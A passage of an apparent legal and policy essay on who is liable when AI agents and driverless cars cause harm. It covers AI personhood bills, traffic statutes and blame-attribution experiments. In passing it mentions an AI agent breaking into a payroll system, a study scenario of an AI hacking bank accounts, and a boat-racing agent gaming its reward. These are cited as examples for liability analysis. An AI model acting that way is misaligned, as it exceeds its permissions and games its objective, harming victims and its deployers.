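Such a ban also doesn't prevent the defence that California barred. A defendant can agree that software isn't a person and still argue that it alone caused the harm, because an intervening cause doesn't have to be a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that when an object causes harm, the law either traces responsibility to a person or treats the event as an "act of god". A ban on personhood confirms that AI is an object but doesn't determine which of these results follows.

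A pending Ohio bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient", bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and void any attempt to hold one liable. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to find that a human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States quotes him. Under the bill, harm from an AI system would be the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if somebody misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" wouldn't by itself reduce anyone's liability.

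Under the Ohio bill, the landlord would be an "owner", because its definition includes anyone who deploys or operates a system. Read literally, the bill makes him responsible for the flood however careful he was. That would be the tenant's best result so far. Her claim would rest on the sentence about owners and users, and the declaration that the AI agent is not sentient would add nothing to it.

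The bill has its own flaws. "Owner" includes anyone who "creates" a system, so a developer might be responsible for all harm as an owner, although another clause limits developers' liability to negligence and defects. A developer's liability then depends largely on whether the words "who directed or employed the AI" apply to owners or only to users. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but the term appears nowhere else in it. A clause making owners responsible for emergent behaviour would have directly addressed the landlord's argument that the AI agent's conduct was unforeseeable.

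The bill was still in a House committee in the spring of 2026. In Missouri, a committee approved a similar bill, the "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act", by ten votes to none. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, the committee replaced the definition of "owner" with definitions of "deployer", "developer" and "end-user". This change may avoid the confusion in Ohio's bill.

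### Should AI have some legal status?

The case for legal status starts from harms for which no human or company is liable. If the landlord, the developer and everyone else took reasonable care, the tenant bears the loss. A legislature could make the AI agent a legal person with duties of its own and require it to have assets or insurance, so that the tenant could claim against it. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar proposal by the legal scholar Alicia Lai, under which an advanced AI system would carry insurance and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The Law Commission mentions two further reasons: developers shielded from liability might innovate more, and a system that could itself be liable might have an incentive to behave safely.

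The argument about innovation is also the main objection, because systems that bear liability in place of their developers act as what the Law Commission calls "liability shields". Suppose the AI agent in Sacramento has $50,000 of insurance. If its liability is additional to the landlord's, the tenant can collect $50,000 at once and sue the landlord for the remaining $30,000 if he was careless. If its liability replaces the landlord's, she can get no more than $50,000, even if he ignored a warning. Under Lai's proposal, developers would not be liable for ordinary carelessness.

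English company law grants limited liability only to companies that register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file accounts. The Law Commission suggests that AI persons with owners would need similar safeguards. The objection about shields also applies to ordinary companies, since a firm can already put its AI agents into a subsidiary with almost no money. Ohio's bill addresses this by letting claimants pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded its subsidiary.

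Personhood also isn't needed to provide money for claims. Legislatures require drivers to carry insurance without making cars legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law, under which enslaved people had no legal personality but could manage a fund for their master. Creditors could claim against the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. The rule on ordered transactions is worth copying because it denies limited liability to people who gave the order.

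Giving AI systems an incentive is a more speculative idea. A fine would affect a system's behaviour only if its developer had trained it to respond to fines, in which case fining the developer seems simpler. The Law Commission adds that courts would still need a standard of care for AI persons, and it doubts that any present system is advanced enough for legal personality.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, whose standing it recognises because of what they are. They think some future AI systems may belong in the second group, and that treating those systems as objects would make the law incoherent, for example when people want to marry robots or leave them money. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025) calls the Ohio bill overbroad for the same reason. But the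 three accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases while treating AI as an object, so their argument isn't a reason to make the Sacramento agent a defendant.

### A system's conduct as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood and propose "operational agency" instead. A court would examine how a system behaved and what its makers built into it, as evidence of human fault. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, meaning that the court treats the system as if it had aims and foresight in order to reach the people responsible. Corporate personhood, by contrast, often prevents a claimant from reaching the people behind the company. They also propose drawing a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, to divide responsibility among them.

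The court would look at three features of the system:

- its goal-directedness, as evidence of what people intended;
- its predictive processing, meaning its ability to estimate likely outcomes, as evidence of what they could foresee;
- its safety architecture, as evidence of whether they took enough care.

This framing deliberately attributes intentions to the system, but it works against the companies. If a developer rewards a system during training for getting around copyright protection, the reward is good evidence that the developer intended infringement. An instruction to maximise users' engagement "at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence instead.

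A system's goals are less reliable evidence of its developer's intention when it pursues something nobody wanted. The staff of California's privacy committee describe an AI system that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was training to play a boat-racing game. It scored more points by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by finishing the race. A court that inferred Amodei's intention from this behaviour would conclude that he wanted the boats to crash. The behaviour shows that he rewarded the wrong thing, which might support a finding of carelessness but not of intention. The same problem would arise in the Hugging Face case if a prosecutor tried to infer OpenAI's intent from its models' conduct.

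Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a model on documents about a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. That would make almost every known risk foreseeable, including flooded basements, because large models train on much of the public internet. Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts would have to work out the limits. A system's specific estimate of a risk is far better evidence that the risk was foreseeable. If an AI agent logged a 30% chance of flooding before switching off a basement pump, the landlord or developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a flood.

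A developer might respond by building systems that record no such estimates. The evidence about safety architecture could discourage this, since a court can ask why software that controls a building's pumps never checked the weather forecast. A tenant's lawyer could raise this ordinary question about reasonable care under AB 316 without any new legal fiction.

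## When software is the legal "driver"

Traffic law assumes that somebody is driving. Speed limits bind the driver, police ticket the driver, and someone who is run over usually sues the driver. Once companies put driverless taxis on public roads, legislatures had to specify who the driver is when no person is driving, and some chose the software. Naming software as the driver goes further than listing "decisions" among a system's outputs, because a driver has legal duties.

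Suppose a police officer sees a driverless taxi run a red light and break a cyclist's leg. The officer has to decide whom to ticket, and the cyclist needs someone to pay for her treatment and lost wages.

### Google's software as the driver

Many American federal safety standards for building cars refer to a driver, which regulations define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the standards applied to a car it was designing with no steering wheel or pedals. Google suggested that the agency could ignore the references to a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position regardless of who sat there.

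NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver, though only for the design that Google had described. Since no occupant could drive this car, the agency reasoned that the driver should be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Treating the software as the driver gave Google only limited help. Under one standard, the driver must be able to reach certain controls and see certain warning lights. NHTSA agreed that the software only had to be able to operate the controls, but it had no test for whether a light is "visible to" a computer, so it couldn't confirm that the car complied. Another standard requires brakes that work "by means of a foot control". The software was the driver for this purpose too, but it can't use a foot control, so NHTSA would have had to change the rule or grant an exemption.

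The letter also did not move any responsibility away from Google. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet the standards, whoever or whatever drives them. Treating the software as the driver was harmless here because the duties in question had never belonged to the driver. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, who called the interpretation significant but stressed that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers".

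### Texas replaces the owner with the software

Traffic rules are different, because they do bind drivers. Texas used to apply them to automated cars through a deeming clause. FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* reproduces the old version, under which the owner of the driving system was "considered the operator" of the car, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The owner therefore got the ticket, even if it was a company and none of its staff were driving.

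In 2025, the Texas Legislature changed who counts as the operator of a self-driving car. Under *S.B. No. 2807*, an engaged automated driving system "is the operator of the vehicle", including when officials check whether the car has obeyed traffic laws. Under the bill's next sentence, any citation goes to the car's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation.

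This changes very little for the officer. The old law treated the owner as the driver, while the new one treats the software as the driver but still allows the officer to ticket a person or company. The new wording is more accurate, and it is no weaker because the legislature specified who must pay.

The cyclist's position is less certain because neither version of the section names anyone she can sue. In the old version, the word "solely" made it hard to use the owner's status in a claim for damages. The new version drops "solely", and "including" suggests that the software is the operator for other purposes as well. A taxi company's lawyer could argue that the careless operator was the software, so the cyclist must find some separate carelessness by the company or a defect in the product. This is close to the argument that AB 316 bars in California. The Act requires liability coverage or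 self-insurance for every such car, but liability insurance pays only if somebody it covers is liable.

The drafters didn't keep to their own definition either. Elsewhere in the Act, a "person" operates driverless cars commercially and commits a separate offence for each day of doing so without authorisation. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* likewise says "the operator" must hold an authorisation, which can't mean the software. After a collision, the duties that Texas law places on drivers fall on the car, on "a person on behalf of" the car, or on any human driver in it. Nobody can punish a car for leaving the scene, and this provision, unlike the one about citations, doesn't settle which person must act, so the agentive wording could leave a gap in liability.

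### California's notices to manufacturers

California's legislature kept the operator a human or other legal person. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines the operator as "the person who is seated in the driver's seat" or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a driverless taxi, that is presumably the company, although a passenger who taps a button to start the ride arguably also engages the technology.

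A definition is little use to an officer who has stopped a car with no one in it. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars that broke traffic laws had "gotten away with it". AB 1777 therefore created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which officers have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. A memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), describes the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

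The statute describes the offence as a violation "by an autonomous vehicle". The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), refers to violations "committed by their vehicles". Both phrases describe the car as the offender, but neither protects the manufacturer, because the notice is addressed to it.

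But the notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. Before the rules were final, the truckers' magazine Land Line reported critics' objections that AB 1777 didn't specify what would happen after a notice, or if a company failed to report one. Under the DMV's rules, a company that withholds a notice can now lose its permit, but the DMV still largely decides what happens after a company reports one.

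Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, is not very concerned about the lack of a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he says a few hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", and that keeping count of the citations might be enough if something happens as a result.

A parking ticket doesn't require a driver, and Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in California, already pays its tickets in San Francisco. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports 4,178 tickets in 2025 and almost as many again by mid-July 2026. The fines came to $957,008 in total, or about $115 each. Waymo got 577 of the tickets on one stretch of street near Pier 39, roughly one a day. A human driver ticketed that often in one place would probably park somewhere else. Waymo says it is working on its parking, and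 its fleet has grown, which explains part of the increase.

A more serious weakness is that the DMV receives each notice from the company accused in it. The DMV has had trouble with companies' accounts before. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It would be safer for officers to send the DMV a copy of each notice themselves.

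The DMV doesn't seem to have published how many notices officers have issued, and its public explanation doesn't connect them with its most drastic step since July. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, although the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Another car appeared to try to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt near the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

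The order didn't require anyone to establish who had been driving. The DMV could issue it because Waymo needs a permit and the regulations of April 2026 allow the department to limit how many cars a company runs, and where and when. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the DMV had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet.

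None of this compensates the cyclist. California requires the manufacturer to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, which can pay her damages if she wins, but she still has to prove negligence or a defective product.

### Britain's insurer pays first

The British Parliament legislated on compensation for injured people before it addressed drivers. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident "when driving itself", the insurer is liable to anyone injured. An injured cyclist must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. She will receive less if she was partly at fault, for example by riding at night without lights.

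The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable under the ordinary law, such as the manufacturer. The expensive dispute over what went wrong in the software is therefore between two companies, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for them to resolve it. If the car's owner had failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer might be able to refuse the owner's claim, but it would still have to pay the cyclist's.

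The phrase "driving itself" is as agentive as any wording in the Texas statute, but it does not leave the cyclist worse off, because the same provision makes the insurer liable.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the driver's other duties. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart designed the scheme, which divides the driver's job among people and companies and gives none of it to the software. The government must authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it as one. Each authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software's developer, which must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The benchmark for safety is a careful and competent human driver. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can investigate that company, fine it, order changes or suspend the authorisation.

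Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, with a person in the driver's seat. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as running a red light. She is still responsible for things like insurance and where the car is parked. If the car signals that she must take over, she has a set time to do so, after which her immunity ends. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator has to oversee it.

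The immunity is fair, since the law can't sensibly invite someone to stop watching the road and then prosecute her for doing so. On its own, it would have removed one defendant without naming another, as the American laws against AI personhood do. Parliament could grant it because the company and the insurer were already answerable. The Act is still largely untested. In 2025 the government was planning to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027.

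### A computer driver with a human's duty of care

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed a different shortcut for American claimants. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver", which would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If a computer driver drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, it would be negligent too, and the manufacturer of the driving system would have to pay.

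The main advantage of Widen and Koopman's rule for the cyclist is lower cost. If a human had run the light, a video of the junction would probably win her case. In a product liability claim against a manufacturer, she may need engineers to examine the software and identify a safer design, and their fees could exceed the damages for a broken leg. Under the rule, the video would again be enough.

A crash in California in October 2021 shows how much technical proof a claimant could be spared if the law treats software as the driver. A test car belonging to Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's account, the cause was tiny rounding errors, which one diagnostic function could wrongly treat as evidence that the car was in the wrong place. The driving system shut itself down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. If the car had injured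 a pedestrian standing by the sign, that person could hardly have discovered the cause without the company's help, but any juror would know that a careful driver doesn't steer into a road divider.

The same crash shows a drafting problem. In Texas, the software is the operator only while it is "engaged", and Pony.ai's software had just switched itself off. Under that definition, a driverless car would have no operator for those 2.5 seconds. California's notices are similarly limited to violations that occur while the technology is engaged. In later work on cars that share the driving with a person, Widen and Koopman suggest keeping the manufacturer responsible for at least ten seconds after the system signals the person to take over. A statute should also cover a system that fails without giving a signal.

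A manufacturer would have to pay whenever its system made a mistake, even if the system crashed far less often than human drivers. Manufacturers can reasonably object to this, but the law treats people the same way. A driver with thirty spotless years behind her is still liable if she misses one red light. A safer system would also face fewer claims, so the manufacturer does benefit from its safety record.

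The human standard may also be too low for the software. A car with sensors on every side might detect a cyclist whom a careful person would have missed, and hit her anyway. She would lose on a strict reading of the proposal, although she could still try a product liability claim. The standard works better for the Cruise crash. No human could have avoided a pedestrian thrown in front of the car, but a reasonable driver would have checked where the pedestrian was before moving off. A jury could distinguish the initial collision from the decision to move off without learning how the software classified objects.

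Agentive wording therefore helps the claimant here, because courts have applied a standard of conduct to drivers for a century, and a second clause makes the manufacturer liable for any breach. The claimant needs both parts, and Texas has only the first in civil claims, which is why the cyclist's position there is so uncertain. A legislature could get the same result without the agentive noun by making the manufacturer liable whenever its car moves in a way that would be negligent if a person were driving. Calling the software a driver is mostly a convenience, but a considerable one, because it saves the legislature from rewriting every rule that mentions drivers. It doesn't work for rules that assume the driver has a body, as Google found with the foot brake.

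### AI agents have no number plate

Legislatures could copy this approach for other AI agents. A statute might, for example, create a "computer loan officer" with a human loan officer's duty of care, and make someone pay damages when the software breaches that duty. Such a statute would cover the AI agent that wrongly told an applicant's employer she had defaulted on a debt.

This would work for tasks that resemble a human job. Driving is a single activity with published rules, and most jurors have done it. But an AI agent may act as buyer, clerk and programmer in the same afternoon, and a court would have to decide which profession's standard to apply.

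Deciding who should pay is harder. Waymo develops its driving system, runs the fleet and holds the permit, while the passenger chooses only the destination, so "the manufacturer" is an easy answer. A bank using an AI agent, by contrast, chooses the agent's goal, writes its instructions and decides which files and accounts it can reach. If the developer had to pay for every breach, it would be paying for some of the bank's mistakes. If the bank had to pay, it would be paying for faults it couldn't have found. Adopting the word "driver" wouldn't settle this, so the statute would have to name the responsible company separately.

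A victim must also be able to find that company. California's notice has to include the car's number plate, which can be traced to a permit holder. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had a record of thousands of actions but no identifier equivalent to a plate.

An AI agent also doesn't usually have to pass anything like a driving test. In California, a company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it can get a permit to test an ordinary car without one, and the DMV can later withdraw it. The freeway order depended on that permit. A bank generally doesn't need a permit to put an AI agent to work, so no official can keep the agent out of payroll systems, for example, while the bank fixes a fault.

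Britain's insurance rule may be the easiest part to extend to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on what the software is called. A legislature could require businesses to insure their AI agents and make the insurer pay first. Insurers would have less data than they do for cars, whose makers reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year before June 2026. One faulty AI agent might also harm thousands of people at once. The applicant would still have to prove that the AI agent caused her loss. Causation is usually obvious after a collision, but much less so after a refused loan.

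## Does the wording change whom people blame?

Calling software a "driver" has legal effect because a statute attaches duties to that word. Agentive language might also directly affect whom people blame. A juror who hears that "the system rejected the applicant" may pay less attention to the bank that used the system. Psychologists have tested this kind of wording, first for accidents caused by people and more recently for AI.

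### A napkin and a candle

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a restaurant fire. Some read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", while others read that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and readers of either could tell that her movements had started the fire.

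Students who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for the others. They also wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689. Each difference was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

In a second study, 179 students first learned how an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame. Agentive wording still raised the average payment from $578 to $731, but the panel's rating mattered much more, with payments averaging $426 after a low rating and $974 after a high one. This suggests that a credible finding of fault would influence jurors more than the choice of verb would.

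In the third study, 589 online participants judged the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, an event most of them already knew about. Participants who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those who read that "part of the bodice tore". The first group also thought he should pay a 53% larger fine. Watching a video of the incident did not remove the effect. The extra blame mainly replaced blame that the second group assigned to chance, and Jackson's share did not change significantly.

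These studies compare sentences that name a human doer with sentences that name no doer. "The candle toppled" names no doer, so it is closer to "the application failed" than to "the system rejected the application". The studies suggest that a bank may get less blame if a report doesn't mention the bank, but they don't show whether naming the software as the doer changes that blame further.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two studies in English and Croatian. The English results matched the originals. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore records the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity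 in the attribution of blame* tested Croatian descriptions of other accidents and found that the wording affected blame for only some of them.

Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) found in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* that wording affected both blame and payment among students in Florida, as did the race of the person in the story. In a related 2011 experiment, readers blamed a criminal more when the verbs described an action in progress ("he was shooting" instead of "he shot"). *A Comment on Eerland et al. (2016)* reports that a later initiative failed to reproduce this result, but suggests that differences between the samples might explain the failure.

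Agentive wording therefore seems to affect blame in English, at least in the story of Mrs. Smith's fire. It is less clear how far the effect extends to other stories and languages.

### Changing the words about an AI

Petersen and Almor (2025) report the closest test of agentive language about AI in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students in South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version first mentioned the company that created the model, then said the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

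The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and the average ratings hardly differed between the two versions. The AI averaged 50 in the agentive version and 49 in the other. The company averaged 72 and 69, so if anything the students held it slightly more responsible in the agentive version.

Petersen and Almor found effects only with a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, agentive wording led students with little experience to assign the AI more responsibility. It also led students to assign the company less, especially those with more experience. The ratings clustered around a few values such as 0, 50 and 100, so they are right that averages could hide an effect. Even so, someone should repeat the study before a legislature relies on it. The agentive version also included the words "tried"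 and "knew", so even a clear result would not have shown whether the grammar or the intentional framing caused it.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found clearer effects. They were interested in a portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500 and promoted as the work of an algorithm, although a Parisian art collective had selected and printed it. Roughly 320 online participants read about an AI that produced art. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as the artist.

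Participants who read the second version held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. Going by the reported test statistics, each shift was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose.

In liability terms, responsibility moved from the user to the developer. If the same happened with loans, describing the scoring system as an actor would hurt an applicant who sued the bank but help one who sued the firm that built the system. But the AI in the second version also acted more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants responded to the language or to the behaviour it described.

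### Changing what the system can do

Other experiments change the machine being described or give readers new facts about it. They are weaker evidence about drafting, because a fact such as a system having chosen its own methods is relevant to whom a juror blames, however it is worded.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reviews studies in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. People also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy had not directly contributed to the task. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, found that training a language model further on the user's own work did not significantly change how much people blamed the user for harmful output, with a partial exception in China.

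*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments most relevant to AI agents. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second study, when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's blame was rated 87 and the AI's 47. The scores were almost the same whether the AI chose both the goal and the means or only the means.

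The bank officer who tells an AI agent to confirm a salary by Friday is like the first user. If the agent breaks into a payroll system, many people would probably blame the agent more than her, whatever verb a lawyer used to describe the break-in.

### Does blaming the system reduce blame for people?

Agentive language reduces accountability only if blame for the system replaces blame for people. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that whether it did depended on how she asked about blame.

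In one of Joo's experiments, 163 participants read about an AI, used by a university, that gave people of high status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some read that the AI was called Tay, was a tall 30-year-old man, liked hiking and had a dog. They rated the AI's fault at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 among those who read a plain description. They also rated the fault of the programmer, the company and the government slightly higher, but not significantly.

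In another experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child, then assigned shares of responsibility that added up to 100%. Giving the AI a name, a guitar and the ability to "make intentional decisions" raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. The programmer's share did not fall. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and neither result would have reached the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. The format also made it harder for the company's share to rise, because every point given to the AI had to come from someone else.

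Some legal questions, such as "Was the bank negligent?", resemble the first format because the answer does not depend on how much the juror also blames the software. Dividing fault among several defendants resembles the second format, so listing the AI on the verdict form could reduce what the companies owe. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from asking for the AI to be listed. But if the AI is left off, its share of the fault may not go to a company. Mock jurors in a study by Nguyen and colleagues often moved it to the victim or the user instead.

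Carro and Lagnado found a similar shift among people. When they added a developer who had skipped security tests to the hacking story, participants judged the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. The AI's scores hardly changed, but the user's fell.

The user's scores also fell when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user had again only asked for money. Participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 among those who had read about a single AI. The two groups came from separate studies, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but it suggests that a deployer's lawyer might gain more from describing the software's components in detail than from using an agentive verb.

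### Companies that blame the algorithm

Research on consumers suggests that a company will be blamed more for its software's errors if it makes the software seem human. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that people forgave a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a person's, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so held it less responsible. People were less forgiving if the algorithm had human features or used machine learning. In *Sorry, Siri*, from the McCombs School of Business, Srinivasan advises companies to publicise that an error was an algorithm's fault, but warns against giving the algorithm a name and a personality. An error by an algorithm called "Charles" damaged attitudes to the brand as much as a human error did.

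"The algorithm made an error" is agentive but doesn't imply that the algorithm has a mind. Blaming the software seems to work best as an excuse when it is worded this way, which is a reason to distinguish agentive language from intentional framing. Critics who worry mainly about companies giving their software a personality may therefore be focusing on the less effective excuse.

Other findings are mixed. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* reports a survey experiment in which Americans judged algorithms more harshly than humans for the same decisions about employment and unemployment. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, writes that people tend to blame the AI first, but blame a company more if it exaggerated what its AI could do. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (2026) concludes that the evidence is stronger for immediate effects on blame and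 trust than for lasting reputational damage.

A customer could also think less badly of a brand after hearing that an algorithm was at fault, and still believe the company should be legally liable. In a YouGov poll, 64% of Britons thought companies should be legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems.

In court, a company may even prefer to say that people made the decisions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit by the families of deceased patients against UnitedHealth, an American insurer. The families allege that an algorithm denied necessary care and that the company knew about its 90% error rate. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

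Killoran and Park argue that blaming an AI can be useful because it can lead investigators to the people responsible. For example, a patient who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may be pointing to an institution that gave its staff no power to overrule the software. This is plausible, but only if somebody investigates. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether blaming an AI leads to an investigation.

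### Why people look for someone to blame

Attribution theory may explain these patterns. Explaining behaviour by character is quick. It also gives people somebody to blame, which explaining it by circumstances may not do. Psychologists call the overuse of character-based explanations the fundamental attribution error.

The standard illustration is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. In the best-known version, about 65% of the volunteers kept giving what they thought were electric shocks, up to 450 volts, because an experimenter told them to continue. This doesn't show that these volunteers were cruel. Psychologists now mostly explain behaviour by both character and situation. Critics have also challenged how Milgram presented and interpreted his results.

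Judges also choose whom to present as the actor. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), an English family sued a cricket club because balls kept landing on their property. Lord Denning, who sided with the club, portrayed the family as newcomers who disliked cricket. Another judge described the balls as falling "like thunderbolts from the heavens", which leaves out the batsmen. He still held the club liable, so using agentive language about an object did not stop him from holding the people behind it responsible.

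In Joo's survey of 180 people about five incidents, participants gave the AI 8% of the responsibility on average, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. They did not overlook the makers of the AI system, although attribution theory suggests that people will. However, the questionnaire listed all four, and a list reminds people of candidates they might have forgotten. Jurors also get a list, because the claimant has to name the defendants, but newspaper readers do not. Agentive wording might therefore do the most harm before the trial, when a victim is deciding whom to sue.

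### How judges use the word "robot"

Experiments on students are weak evidence about judges. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) studied how American judges use the word "robot" when the case isn't about a machine. He searched headnotes, the short summaries of a case's legal points. Lawyers write these after the decision, so they are an imperfect guide to a judge's own language.

Judges mostly used "robot" to mean a person without discretion. A judge must not apply the law like a robot, and a witness who testifies like one is not credible. Someone who commits a crime under another person's "robotic" control may escape punishment. In that last use, judges excuse the person who acted and direct attention to whoever was in control.

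A judge who thinks of an AI system as this kind of robot would presumably look for the person who programmed it. That would help most claimants, but Calo warns that this view is outdated because robots increasingly behave in ways their makers did not plan. The Singapore judges who traced a trading program's knowledge to its programmer relied on much the same view.

Nobody seems to have published a count of agentive verbs about AI in statutes or judgments, so the claim that they are increasingly common rests on examples. The closest thing to such a count is Fausey and Boroditsky's search of the records of 197,745 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Trials whose records included "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, compared with 70% for "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the figures were 77% and 57%.

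Fausey and Boroditsky point out that this doesn't show the verbs caused the verdicts, since witnesses may have used agentive verbs when the defendant was more obviously guilty. An experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation: people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional used more agentive verbs. Zhou, Smith and Lee can't separate cause from effect either. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, they examined over 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong, and found that the grammar differed between posts that got different verdicts.

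At least one court has considered the question directly. In *Jansson v. Bowen* (2008), challengers objected to the verb in the title of a California ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry". The judge ruled that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Fausey and Boroditsky's results suggest that the judge was too confident.

### What a test of verdicts would need

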